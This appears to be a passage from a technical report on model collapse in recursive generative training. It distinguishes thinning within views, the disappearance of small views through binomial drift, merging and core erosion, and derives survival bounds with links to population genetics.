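# Thinning within views and the disappearance of small views under recursive training

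## Recursive fitting and the ways a mixture can lose variety

A generative model is a program trained on examples, such as sentences, images or numbers, to produce new examples of the same kind. In recursive training, each model trains wholly or partly on the output of the model before it. Developers may do this on purpose, because human-made data are running short. It can also happen by accident, when a web crawl collects model output along with other data. Since 2023, researchers have usually called the resulting damage model collapse. Part of that damage is a loss of variety, which takes several forms that researchers have often conflated under this one name.

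### One round of the loop

Suppose a town asks its residents whether to close the centre to cars. Of the comments, 90% favour closure and 10% oppose it, and each side uses eight arguments equally often. A researcher fits a model to the comments by recording how often each argument occurs, and this first model reproduces the shares exactly. She draws 100 new comments from it, discards the originals, fits a second model to the new comments, and draws again. Each round of fitting a model and drawing from it is called a generation.

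On average, ten of the 100 new comments oppose closure. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of three, so a draw with only seven is unremarkable. The second model, fitted to that draw, gives opponents a share of 7%. The original comments are no longer used, so nothing in the procedure corrects the share towards 10%, and the next draw will vary around 7% instead.

The same seven comments contain, on average, just under five of the eight arguments against closure. The missing arguments now have a recorded frequency of zero, so no later model in the chain can produce them. The 93 comments on the other side almost certainly include all eight arguments in favour. A single round has therefore reduced both the opponents' share and their range of arguments.

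In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of loop on numerical data. They started with two bell-shaped clusters of points, fitted a two-cluster model, drew a thousand points from it, and refitted the model to those points. They repeated this for 2,000 generations without keeping any original data. The first fit was close, but by generation 50 the fitted clusters no longer matched the real ones, and by generation 2,000 the model had almost no variance left. The plots show that the loop can end this way, but one example can't show how often or how soon it does.

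### Mixtures, weights and spread

The town's comments form a mixture: a distribution made of several component distributions. In symbols,

f(x) = p₁f₁(x) + p₂f₂(x) + … + p_K f_K(x),

where each f is a component and each p is its weight. The weights sum to one. Drawing from a mixture takes two steps, first picking a component with probability equal to its weight and then drawing an item from that component. With one common group and one rare one the formula shrinks to (1 − p)H₋ + pH₊, the form in which Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, write their reference data.

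The weight p of a component is the share of samples it produces. Its component count, m = np, is the average number of samples it contributes when each generation draws n samples. The opponents of closure had a weight of 0.1 and a component count of 10. A view with a weight of 0.01 in a sample of 1,000 has the same count. The count will often matter more than the weight below.

Spread is the variety within one component. For continuous data, it is the variance, the average squared distance from the component's mean. For discrete items, such as arguments, it depends on how many there are and how evenly the probability is divided among them. Entropy combines the two in one number, the sum of −q log₂ q over items with probabilities q, measured in bits. Eight equally likely arguments have an entropy of 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of items, which is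 8 here. This number drops towards 1 if one argument comes to dominate, even when the other seven still appear occasionally.

Most of the theory assumes that each generation fits its model by maximum likelihood. This means choosing the parameter values under which the observed sample would have been most probable. For categories the answer is simply the observed proportions, so the researcher who counted arguments was already using maximum likelihood. For a single Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, the answer is the sample mean together with the average squared deviation from it. (Shumailov and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes a slight downward bias in the variance.)

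A mixture of Gaussians is harder to fit because the data points have no labels showing which component each came from. The procedure has to estimate the weights, means and variances together. Without labels, it can group the points wrongly as well as misestimate these values, a problem the town example did not show. *ForTIFAI* (2025), a work on delaying collapse, uses mixtures fitted this way as its simplest test case.

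The last choice is which data each generation trains on. In the replace regime, it trains only on samples from the previous model, as in the town. In the accumulate regime, it trains on the original data plus all samples generated since. After t rounds the accumulated pool holds n(t + 1) items. The number of real items stays at n, so their share shrinks towards zero. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two regimes on text, molecules and images, and found that errors grew much faster under replacement than under accumulation, if they grew there at all. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, added an intermediate regime in which the pool accumulates but each model trains on a subsample of fixed size, because computing budgets may not keep pace with the pool.

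### Early and late collapse

The 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" and divided the process into two stages. In early collapse, the model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution, its improbable events. In late collapse, it "entangles different modes of the original distributions", where a mode is a peak around which data cluster. The resulting distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has very small variance.

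The journal version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), drops the entangling of modes from the definition and keeps the poor resemblance and the reduced variance. It also lists three sources of error that compound over the generations. The main one is statistical, because a finite sample can always miss something. The second is limited expressiveness, where the family of models cannot represent the data however many samples there are. The third comes from the learning procedure, for example from the choice of objective.

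Both versions of the definition usefully describe what researchers saw, but neither identifies a single kind of loss. An argument for closure that only a few supporters use is improbable, so it belongs to the tail of the distribution. If there are few enough opponents, so does everything they write. Early collapse therefore covers both the loss of a majority's less common arguments and the complete disappearance of a minority, which are very different outcomes for the town.

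Small variance does not identify how variety was lost either. For a single Gaussian, it must mean that the curve has narrowed. A mixture of several separated components cannot reach near-zero variance by narrowing alone, because points at two distant locations still vary a good deal even if each component has shrunk to a dot. All but one of the components must also have lost their weight, or their means must have come together. The 2024 paper contains both cases. Its discrete example ends in a single state, and its Gaussian example ends with zero variance around a mean that has drifted.

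Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and counted eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. Three of the eight concern variety: variance that falls towards zero, real modes that disappear or become entangled, and real tail data that disappear. They match early collapse to the lost tails and the 2023 version of late collapse to the lost or entangled modes. This is a clear improvement, but it still groups the disappearance of a mode with the blurring of two modes, as does *Context Collapse* (2026), which restates the list.

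The field still has no agreed definition of collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that no general definition exists. Xie and Hu's survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), defines collapse as falling performance, which need not involve a loss of variety.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a Gaussian is repeatedly fitted to a fixed number of samples, the expected distance between the fitted and the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the fitted mean drifts ever further from the true one, but a reader who has just met the definition would naturally attribute the growth to vanishing tails. Such drift can change what a component contains without reducing its weight or spread, so it does not count as a loss of variety here, though it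 may well be harmful.

### Four losses

A view is a position on a question, such as being for or against closure, and a phrasing is one way of stating or arguing for that position. We assume that each component of the mixture represents one view and that the component's spread represents the variety of that view's phrasings. This assumption is convenient but may be wrong, because a model fitted to text may not divide it by opinion. We test the assumption in a later section.

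Thinning is a fall in a component's spread, measured by its variance or entropy, while its weight stays above zero. For example, opponents still write a tenth of the comments, but nearly all of them now say that the shops will lose trade. Thinning can affect a view of any size, and a majority view may thin without anyone noticing because its position still appears on every page.

A component disappears when its weight reaches zero. In the town example, every comment now favours closure. Under the replace regime with maximum likelihood, the loss is permanent, because a component that contributes no samples gets a weight of zero in the next fit and so contributes no samples to the fit after that.

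Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so experimenters need a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues record a failure when the final model's probability of generating a group is below half of the group's original share. They check only the last generation, so a group that falls below half earlier and then recovers does not count as a failure. This cutoff is a sensible warning, but a group at 40% of its original share has not disappeared in the sense used here, because it can still grow back.

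Merging occurs when one fitted component replaces two, so the difference between them is lost. Comments for and against closing the centre might be replaced by comments in favour of closing it at weekends, which nobody had proposed. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate limited expressiveness with the simplest case, in which a single Gaussian is fitted to data from two and is wrong even with unlimited data. *GGMPs* (2026), which studies mixture models without recursive training, shows that if a fitted component covers two true ones with means μ_a and μ_b, in proportions α and 1 − α, its variance is at least α(1 − α)(μ_a − μ_b)². Much of its probability then lies between the true peaks, where there was little or no data.

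A mixture can also lose variety for reasons other than a lack of components. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines generators that turn noise into samples step by step. If the process stops a little early, at time t₀, some noise remains in every sample, and each further generation adds more. For two equal Gaussians centred at −a and a, each with variance s², the samples that have gone through r rounds keep two peaks only if r·t₀ < log(1 + a² − s²). With a = 3, s = 1 and t₀ = 0.1, this holds for the first 21 rounds and fails at the 22nd. The paper describes this as modes disappearing, but in this report's terms it is merging, because each Gaussian still supplies half the samples and the two blur into each other. Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar with handwritten digits, where by generation 20 the images looked like a blend of different digits.

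Core erosion is harder to spot because a group keeps its measured share while its most typical members become rare. In the town, a tenth of the comments still count as opposed, but most of them are supporters' complaints about parking and hardly any argue against closure. Zhang and colleagues formalise this with a rare region A, containing everything that counts as part of the group, and a smaller core B inside it, containing the most typical examples. The group's share is the probability of A, and core erosion is a fall in the probability of B that does not show up in the probability of A. After six rounds of their image experiment, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

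Core erosion is nearly the reverse of thinning, though the two are easy to confuse. Core erosion removes a group's most typical members, whereas thinning narrows the group's range and may leave only those members. An eroded group's range may even have widened, because items from the majority have drifted across the boundary and now count towards its share.

The four ways of losing variety can also occur together. A view that contributes one comment to a sample can pass on at most one phrasing, so a view whose weight falls steeply also thins. But a view can thin without losing weight. For example, all the opponents could repeat a single slogan and still make up a tenth of the comments indefinitely.

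### Why one diversity score cannot separate them

It would be convenient to track all this with one number for the variety of the whole output. Entropy is the natural candidate, and it splits neatly into parts. Let V be the view of a randomly drawn comment and X its phrasing. If no phrasing belongs to two views, the phrasing settles the view, and the total entropy is

H(X) = H(V) + p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + p_K H_K,

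where H(V) is the entropy of the weights and each H with a number is the entropy of the phrasings within one view. In words, total entropy equals the entropy of the view plus the average entropy within views. If some phrasings do serve two views ("think of the children" might appear on both sides), the total is lower than this sum by the uncertainty about the view that remains after reading the comment.

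The town begins with two sides weighted 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.47 bits of entropy. Each side has eight equally likely phrasings, which adds 3 bits, for a total of 3.47 bits. The table compares this starting state with three later states that recursive training might produce.

| State of the comments | Entropy of the view (bits) | Average entropy within views (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
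| Start: weights 0.9 and 0.1, eight phrasings each | 0.47 | 3.00 | 3.47 |
| Small view gone, large view keeps eight phrasings | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Weights unchanged, about 5.8 effective phrasings each | 0.47 | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Weights 0.7 and 0.3, about 6 effective phrasings each | 0.88 | 2.59 | 3.47 |

An analyst who sees only the total drop from 3.47 to 3.0 cannot tell whether the opponents have vanished or both sides remain, each with about a quarter fewer effective phrasings. The last row is perhaps more worrying, because the score does not change. Chance has moved the weights closer together, which raises the entropy of the view and exactly offsets the thinning inside both views.

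The problem gets worse as the view gets smaller. If the opponents had made up 1% of the comments, with the same eight phrasings, their disappearance would have lowered the total by only 0.08 bits, about as much as a fall from 8 to 7.6 effective phrasings on both sides. An overall score is therefore least sensitive to the loss of small views, which are the most likely to disappear.

Variance divides in the same fashion. With component means μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and an overall mean μ, the total variance is the average variance within components plus the variance between their means:

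Var(X) = Σ pₖσₖ² + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)².

For two components a distance d apart, the second sum equals p(1 − p)d². If the weights are again 0.9 and 0.1, the variance within each component is 1, and the means are 2 apart, the second sum is 0.36 and the total variance is 1.36. The total falls to 1 if the small component disappears, but also if both components survive and the variance within each thins to 0.64.

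Unlike entropy, variance depends on how far apart the views are. With means 4 apart, the between-component variance would be 1.44, so the total would stay above 1 even if both components were thinned to single points. For real opinions, this distance depends on how the analyst turns text into numbers, so losing the same view may reduce variance a lot under one encoding and very little under another.

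Merging two distinguishable positions into one reduces variety without lowering the total variance or the entropy. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood to a large sample from the two components with means 2 apart has a variance of 1.36, the same as the mixture's. Its entropy is higher than the mixture's, because a Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given variance.

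Reporting the two parts separately solves some of this. Given reliable labels for the views, an analyst can watch the weights for disappearance and the within-view entropies for thinning, but both measures can miss core erosion. Suppose the opponents' eight phrasings were two central arguments with a probability of 0.35 each and six marginal ones with 0.05 each, for an entropy of 2.36 bits. If all eight drift to equal probability, the central arguments fall from 70% of the opponents' comments to 25%, while the view's weight stays the same and its entropy rises to 3 bits. Detecting this loss requires a separate measurement of the core.

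Even with the right measurements, the analyst must decide in advance what counts as a component. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on an accumulating set of face pictures, the later output still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. An analyst who treats people with glasses as a separate component would conclude that a component has disappeared, while one who treats glasses as a variation within a component would call the same change thinning.

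## How a component's spread shrinks

Suppose all opponents of closing the town centre make the same point, and their comments differ only in tone. An analyst scores each comment's tone, with 0 for a typical comment, positive numbers for angrier ones and negative numbers for milder ones. The scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A model of these comments alone has a single component, which can't lose weight to another, so recursive training can only change its spread and centre.

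### One generation

In the replace regime, each generation draws n scores from the current Gaussian and takes their mean and variance as the parameters of the next one. A score drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ equals μ + σz, where z is a draw from the standard Gaussian. The scores' deviations from their own mean are therefore σ times the deviations of the z's, and the new variance is

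σ²ₖ₊₁ = σ²ₖ × χ²ₙ₋₁ / (n − 1).

Here χ²ₙ₋₁ is a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so it behaves like the sum of n − 1 squared standard Gaussian draws. The count is one short of n because deviations from a sample mean always sum to zero. The formula uses the unbiased estimator, which divides by n − 1.

The multiplier χ²ₙ₋₁/(n − 1) has an average of 1 and a variance of 2/(n − 1), whatever the current mean and spread. After k generations, the variance is the original variance times k independent multipliers of this kind.

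For n = 5, the draws 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2 have a mean of 0.1, and their squared deviations add up to 2.98. Dividing by four gives a new variance of 0.745. The table continues the chain with four more multipliers, chosen so that all five average exactly 1. The last column uses the same draws but divides by five, as maximum likelihood requires.

| Generation | Multiplier | Variance, dividing by 4 | Variance, dividing by 5 |
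|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.600 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.755 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The multipliers average 1, but the variance under the unbiased estimator still ends at 0.40 because the multipliers compound. For example, a rise of 60% followed by a fall of 65% leaves 56% of the starting amount.

### Why chains thin while the average stays put

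The unbiased estimator does not prevent thinning, even though it keeps the expected variance equal to the original variance in every generation. The multiplier averages 1, so the variance is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value.

A simpler multiplier shows why. Suppose the variance starts at 1, and each coin toss multiplies it by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. After ten tosses, the average variance over all possible chains is still 1, but a chain with five heads and five tails has a variance of 0.24, and only 17% of chains are above 1. One chain in 1,024 reaches 58, and a few chains with large variances like this keep the average at 1.

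If we write the chi-squared multiplier as 1 + x, then x has mean 0 and variance 2/(n − 1). Since ln(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2, the logarithm of the multiplier averages about −1/(n − 1), or −1/n for large n. After k generations, the log variance has fallen by about k/n, with a standard deviation of about √(2k/n). The fall grows with k and the standard deviation only with √k, so the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

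The figures below are for n = 100 and are calculated by treating the log variance as normally distributed, which is accurate enough at this sample size.

| Generation | Average variance | Average standard deviation | Median standard deviation | Chains above starting variance | Median standard deviation, dividing by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 41% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 24% | 0.36 |
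| 500 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 6% | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 1% | 0.00004 |

After ten generations, two in five chains still have more spread than they began with, so an experimenter who runs one short chain may see a view become more varied. A single long run can also be ambiguous. In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues plotted one run for each of several sample sizes, from 100 to ten million, and found that the mean and standard deviation moved significantly unless the samples were very large, roughly 100,000 or more. At a sample size of 100,000, the formula gives a systematic fall in variance of only 1% over 1,000 generations, while the scatter due to chance is about 14%. A visible change in one such run is therefore weak evidence of thinning.

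Recovery becomes less likely as a view's variance shrinks. The variance is a martingale that can't go below zero, so it has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its present value. If it has dropped to 1% of the original, it has at most a 1% chance of ever fully recovering. Unlike a discrete phrasing, which can vanish in a single draw, a Gaussian's variance never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of generations.

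### The choice of divisor

Maximum likelihood divides by n, which multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n each generation. This adds another 1/n to the fall in the average logarithm of the variance, for a total of about 2/n. About half of the thinning under maximum likelihood therefore comes from a bias that dividing by n − 1 would remove. The other half comes from multiplying random numbers together and remains after the correction.

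She could correct further by dividing by n − 2, which almost exactly cancels the downward drift of the variance's logarithm. But the expected variance then grows by about 1/n per generation, and the logarithm still moves randomly up and down. With n = 100, one standard deviation of that movement after 1,000 generations changes the variance by a factor of about 90 in either direction. A fixed correction can therefore stop the systematic thinning, but it can't keep the spread near its original value.

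### How long the spread lasts

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved an explicit bound on the spread that remains. For n ≥ 3 and any threshold ε, the standard deviation after k generations satisfies

Pr(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) · exp(−k/(4n − 1)).

The proof tracks the average standard deviation, which falls even though the average variance does not. By a known inequality for gamma functions, the square root of the multiplier has an average of at most exp(−1/(4n − 1)), which is below 1. After k generations, the average standard deviation is therefore at most σ₀ · exp(−k/(4n − 1)). The result then follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε.

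The bound is valid but loose. With n = 100, it guarantees that after about 2,100 generations the standard deviation has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a tenth of its original value. The normal approximation puts that point at roughly generation 1,300, and half of all chains have fallen below a tenth by about generation 450. Suresh and colleagues list the gap between their bound and the exact time as an open problem. They also note that the bound holds for the maximum-likelihood divisor, though it doesn't reflect the faster thinning that results, with the average standard deviation falling at about 3/(4n) per generation instead of 1/(4n).

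Suresh and colleagues write more simply in their abstract that the standard deviation reaches zero "roughly at n iterations". Thinning does take a number of generations proportional to n, but in the table half of the unbiased chains still have at least 60% of their standard deviation at generation n. They conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice because n is very large. For one view in a mixture, however, the relevant number is its component count m = np, assuming the fit correctly separates that view's samples from the rest. A view with weight p = 0.0001 in a million samples has a count of 100, and thins roughly as in the table.

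The number of samples, Mᵢ, can vary with the generation i. *Context Collapse* proves that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 exactly when the sum of all the 1/Mᵢ is infinite. This corrects an earlier claim by Alemohammad and colleagues that the variance vanishes however fast the sample size grows. If Mᵢ grows in proportion to i, the variance still goes to zero, but very slowly. With Mᵢ = 100i, the sum reaches only 0.075 after 1,000 generations, so the typical variance has fallen by about 7%. If Mᵢ grows in proportion to i², some spread remains with positive probability. These results apply to models that discard the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) analyses the different case of Gaussians refitted to all the data accumulated so far.

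Real comments also vary in more than tone. The proof in *Context Collapse* covers Gaussians in any number of dimensions, and when there is more than one, thinning is uneven. A sample of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so if a view contributes ten comments and the analyst scores 100 features, the next fit varies in at most nine directions. Even with many more samples than features, chance exaggerates the differences in spread between directions at every refit. In the long run, the log variance falls by about 1/n per generation in the widest direction, 2/n in the next and 3/n in the third. The opponents' comments might still range from mild to angry long after they have stopped differing in other ways.

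### Two views that stay apart

Suresh and colleagues also studied a mixture of two Gaussians with means −μ and μ, a shared variance σ² and weights fixed at one half. In the town, these would be two camps of equal size, each with its own centre and range of comments. Each generation draws n unlabelled points and estimates μ and σ together.

The average of x² in this mixture is μ² + σ². The maximum-likelihood estimates always make μ̂² + σ̂² equal to the mean of the squared sample values, whose expected value is again μ² + σ². The sum μ² + σ² is therefore a martingale, and since it can't be negative, it converges to a finite value in almost every chain. No similar constraint keeps σ² from shrinking. The sum can converge with σ at zero and μ above zero, where each camp has shrunk to a single comment but the two camps remain apart.

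When the two components have equal weights, μ² is the variance between them and σ² is the variance within them. Thinning reduces the variance within components and increases the variance between them, leaving the total unchanged on average. If μ = 2 and σ = 1 at the start, the total is 5. If the total stays near 5 as the spread vanishes, the means end near −2.24 and 2.24, slightly further apart than at the start.

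For this mixture, Suresh and colleagues proved that Pr(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε) · exp(−k/(4n)), again for n ≥ 3. The theorem covers an approximation to maximum likelihood rather than the exact method, whose equations have no explicit solution. The approximation's estimated variance exceeds the variance of the absolute values |x| by at most a tiny factor, about 0.1% at n = 10. Taking absolute values folds the left component onto the right one, which is nearly the same as assigning each point to a component by its sign.

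This does little harm when the camps are far apart. When they overlap, it underestimates the spread even with unlimited data: for μ = σ = 1, the variance of |x| is 0.64 instead of 1. Part of the early shrinkage in the theorem may therefore come from the estimator rather than from finite sampling. Suresh and colleagues also simulated the exact estimator, but they leave open how long collapse takes with it.

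Exact maximum likelihood can also merge the camps. For some samples its equations have no finite solution, and the estimate is then μ̂ = 0, a single Gaussian centred between the two original means. In this model the merger need not be permanent, because the fit will have two components again if the next sample happens to have lighter tails than a Gaussian.

Neither camp can disappear, because the model does not estimate the weights. With ten draws per generation, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all ten come from the same camp. Even then, the next model still places half of its probability on the missing camp, because the fit depends only on the absolute values. The theorem shows that two camps can lose all their internal variety and both survive. It cannot show that a small camp would survive, because that depends on a weight that is free to change.

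### Where a thinned view ends up

The centre of a component moves as its spread shrinks. Each new mean equals the old one plus a random step with variance σₖ²/n, so a view's mean moves most while the view is still varied and hardly moves once it has thinned. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 chains that started from a standard Gaussian with 100 samples per generation. The standard deviation tended to zero in every chain, and the means settled at different values.

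For maximum likelihood, the typical distance follows from the expected variance in generation k, which is σ₀²(1 − 1/n)ᵏ. Adding up the variances of all the steps gives the final mean a variance of exactly σ₀². The view therefore shrinks to a single point, whose position has the same mean and variance as one random draw from the original distribution. This is similar to picking one opponent's comment at random and having everyone repeat it from then on, so a camp that was mild on the whole could end up represented by one of its angriest comments.

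With the unbiased estimator, the variance of the mean across chains is kσ₀²/n, which grows without limit as k increases. *Context Collapse* shows that the mean still settles in almost every chain. As with the variance, the difference comes from a few chains whose spread has grown.

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that drift of the mean and contraction of the variance contribute equally to the total information loss. It adds that estimating the variance, rather than knowing it, doubles the rate of loss, and that no estimator can do fundamentally better.

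Relative entropy, the average log ratio between the fitted and the original probability over draws from the fitted model, reproduces these claims for a single Gaussian in the replace regime. With the unbiased estimator, its expected value after k generations is about k/n, half from the squared movement of the mean and half from the fall in the log variance. If the variance were known, only the half from the mean would remain. Dividing by n also gives about k/n, and dividing by n − 2 gives the same initial rate but faster growth later, so changing the divisor does not help.

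However, the equal split depends on the measure. Shumailov and colleagues used the squared Wasserstein distance, which for two Gaussians is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. To leading order, its expected value is 1.5σ₀²k/n, and the difference in means accounts for two thirds of that.

The mean's contribution to the loss also depends on averaging over chains. With the unbiased estimator, the average contribution keeps growing because of rare chains with a large spread. With maximum likelihood, it can't exceed one half in expectation, while the total loss keeps rising by 1/n per generation. In almost any single chain, under either estimator, the mean settles and the log variance keeps falling, so contraction eventually accounts for nearly all of the loss.

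## How a small component's weight reaches zero

With labelled samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a component's weight is the fraction of samples with its label, so the weight can reach exactly zero, unlike a Gaussian's variance.

### The binomial step

Suppose the current model gives opponents of closure a weight pₖ. The number of opposing comments among the next n is binomial, which means it counts the successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability pₖ. The next weight is that number divided by n, so

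n·pₖ₊₁ ~ Binomial(n, pₖ).

The new weight has an expected value of pₖ and a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n, so it varies randomly but does not fall on average. After 1,000 generations of 100 comments each, opponents would still write 10% of the comments on average across many chains, but almost every chain would contain only one side.

The weight stops changing for good once a draw contains no opponents (a weight of zero) or only opponents (a weight of one). Every chain eventually reaches one of these absorbing states, as long as no data come in from elsewhere. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, shows that even a minor outside source of samples changes the long-run behaviour. Because the average weight across chains stays constant, a view that starts at weight p must take over in a fraction p of chains and disappear in the rest, so one town in ten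 would end up with only opponents. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved this for any number of tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model produces. The probability that a token ends up as the only one left equals its initial share.

A view's share usually shrinks over a run of unlucky draws before one draw misses the view entirely. If opponents have a 10% share, the chance that 100 comments include none from them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 3% the chance is 5%, and at 1% it is 37%.

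A word missing from one generation's sample is lost for good only if that sample replaces the whole corpus. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, also analyses a corpus in which each generation replaces only a fraction α of the text with M newly generated words. A word's expected share stays constant, as before, but its variance per generation falls to α²p(1 − p)/M, where p is the word's current share. If α is one half, a batch without the word halves the word's share, and it can still recover.

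The binomial formula also requires independent draws. In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) studied chains of learners whose samples have an order. One of their examples, a process that strictly alternates between two symbols, never drifts, because any sufficiently long sample leads the next learner to the same rule. Real comments are not independent either, since people copy one another, but copying would make the counts vary more than the binomial formula implies.

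### Drift in population genetics

Geneticists studied this recursion long before anyone trained a language model. Kimura (1962) credits Ronald Fisher with the first quantitative treatment, in 1922, of how chance affects a mutant gene's fate, and credits J. B. S. Haldane in 1927 and Sewall Wright in 1931 with equivalent results.

The Wright–Fisher model describes a population of constant size whose generations do not overlap. Each member of the new generation copies its gene variant, or allele, from a parent picked at random, and several offspring can share a parent. No allele has an advantage, and no copying errors occur. The number of copies of an allele in the next generation therefore follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of opposing comments. Geneticists call the resulting random change genetic drift. An allele reaches fixation when every member of the population carries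 it.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the analogy to language models, with words in place of alleles. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, makes the correspondence more precise by treating the sample a model trains on as the population and the items in that sample as individuals. The relevant population size is therefore the number of items sampled per generation, regardless of the number of models.

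Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, developed a general theory of how long drift takes, approximating the jumps between generations by a continuous random motion. For n copies, the average number of generations until a variant with initial share p disappears, counting only the chains in which it does, is

−2n · p ln p / (1 − p).

Most genetics texts use 4N instead of 2n, because N individuals with two copies of each gene carry 2N copies in total. Mitochondrial DNA is inherited as a single copy, so *Deeply divergent archaic mitochondrial genome provides lower time boundary*, a study of Neanderthals, uses the single-copy version. Its formula, −2N(1 − p) ln(1 − p)/p, is for fixation, and swapping p and 1 − p gives the formula above.

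For the town's opponents, with p = 0.1 and n = 100, the average time to disappearance is 51 generations. A view with a weight of 0.01 in samples of 1,000 also has a component count of 10, but its average is 93 generations. At a weight of 0.00001 in samples of a million, the count is again 10 and the average is 230. The average rises because in a minority of chains the view first grows large and then takes very long to vanish, and in a larger sample it can grow to a higher count.

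The few small views that take over the whole sample do so in about 2n generations on average. Kimura found in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant* that the standard deviation of this time is a little over half its mean.

### The chance of lasting k generations

An average stretched by a few long chains is a poor guide to the risk over ten or twenty generations. Suresh and colleagues bounded that risk directly. If an item has a share p of the original data set, its chance of still being present after k generations is at least

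1 − exp(−np · gₖ),

where g₁ = 1 and each later value follows from gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ). For rare items the bound is close to exact.

The recursion for g comes from following a single copy. While an item is rare, each of its copies produces one copy in the next draw on average, and the number is approximately Poisson, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. The chance of producing none is e⁻¹, or 37%. If a copy's line of descent lasts a given number of generations with probability s, the number of its immediate copies whose own lines last that long is also Poisson, with mean s, so the original line lasts one more generation with probability 1 − e⁻ˢ. Starting from s = 1 and applying this rule repeatedly gives the values of gₖ, which are 1, 0.63, 0.47, 0.37, 0.31 and so on. An item with np copies disappears only if all their lines die out, and the probability of that over k generations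 is exp(−np · gₖ).

Suresh and colleagues proved that gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k. For a count of 10, these bounds put the chance of disappearance after ten generations between 5% and 37%. Iterating the formula gives g₁₀ = 0.172 and a chance of 18%. The chance reaches 50% at about generation 27. The table gives figures for other counts, assuming that the weight remains small.

| Generation | gₖ | Gone, initial count 1 | Gone, initial count 10 | Gone, initial count 100 | Average count of survivors that began with 10 |
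|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | under 0.01% | almost 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.172 | 84% | 18% | almost 0% | 12 |
| 27 | 0.069 | 93% | 50% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 98% | 82% | 14% | 56 |
| 286 | 0.007 | 99% | 93% | 50% | 149 |

The last column follows from the constant average: if half of all such views have disappeared, the remaining half must have doubled on average. An analyst who looks only at the minority views still present in generation 27 would therefore see growth, and might conclude that recursive training favours minorities.

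If a component starts with ten times the count, it takes roughly ten times as many generations for its risk of disappearing to reach one half. Suresh and colleagues describe the time to forget a word as approximately linear in the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

Suresh and colleagues compared the result with experiments on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it using recorded frequencies. Each model generated a million tokens, to which they fitted the next model, and they ran five such chains for each type of model. Summing the survival probabilities over the vocabulary gives a lower bound on the expected number of distinct tokens left. The theorem covers only the simplest of these models, which ignores the preceding tokens, but they report that the bound stayed tight for longer contexts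 too. All these models work by counting, so the experiments can't show whether a neural network loses tokens at the same rate.

In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) did test a small neural network. They studied how soon the first of many items disappears. They approximate the probability that a single item has disappeared by generation k as exp(−2np/k), which replaces gₖ with its long-run value of 2/k, and they multiply the survival probabilities of all the items together. The first loss comes early when there are many small views. With twenty views that each have a count of 10, the values of gₖ above give each view a 4% chance of disappearing by generation 5, and a 59% chance that at least one has disappeared by then.

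Benati and colleagues trained a network to predict sequences that moved at random among 30 states, then trained it repeatedly on its own output, with 100,000 samples per generation. In 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after 311 generations on average, and the distribution of times closely matched the formula. They conclude that sampling noise governs the timing in this setting, whatever the architecture. But they tested only one small architecture, and 100 repetitions could miss a moderate difference between the observed and predicted distributions.

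### The earlier bound on total collapse

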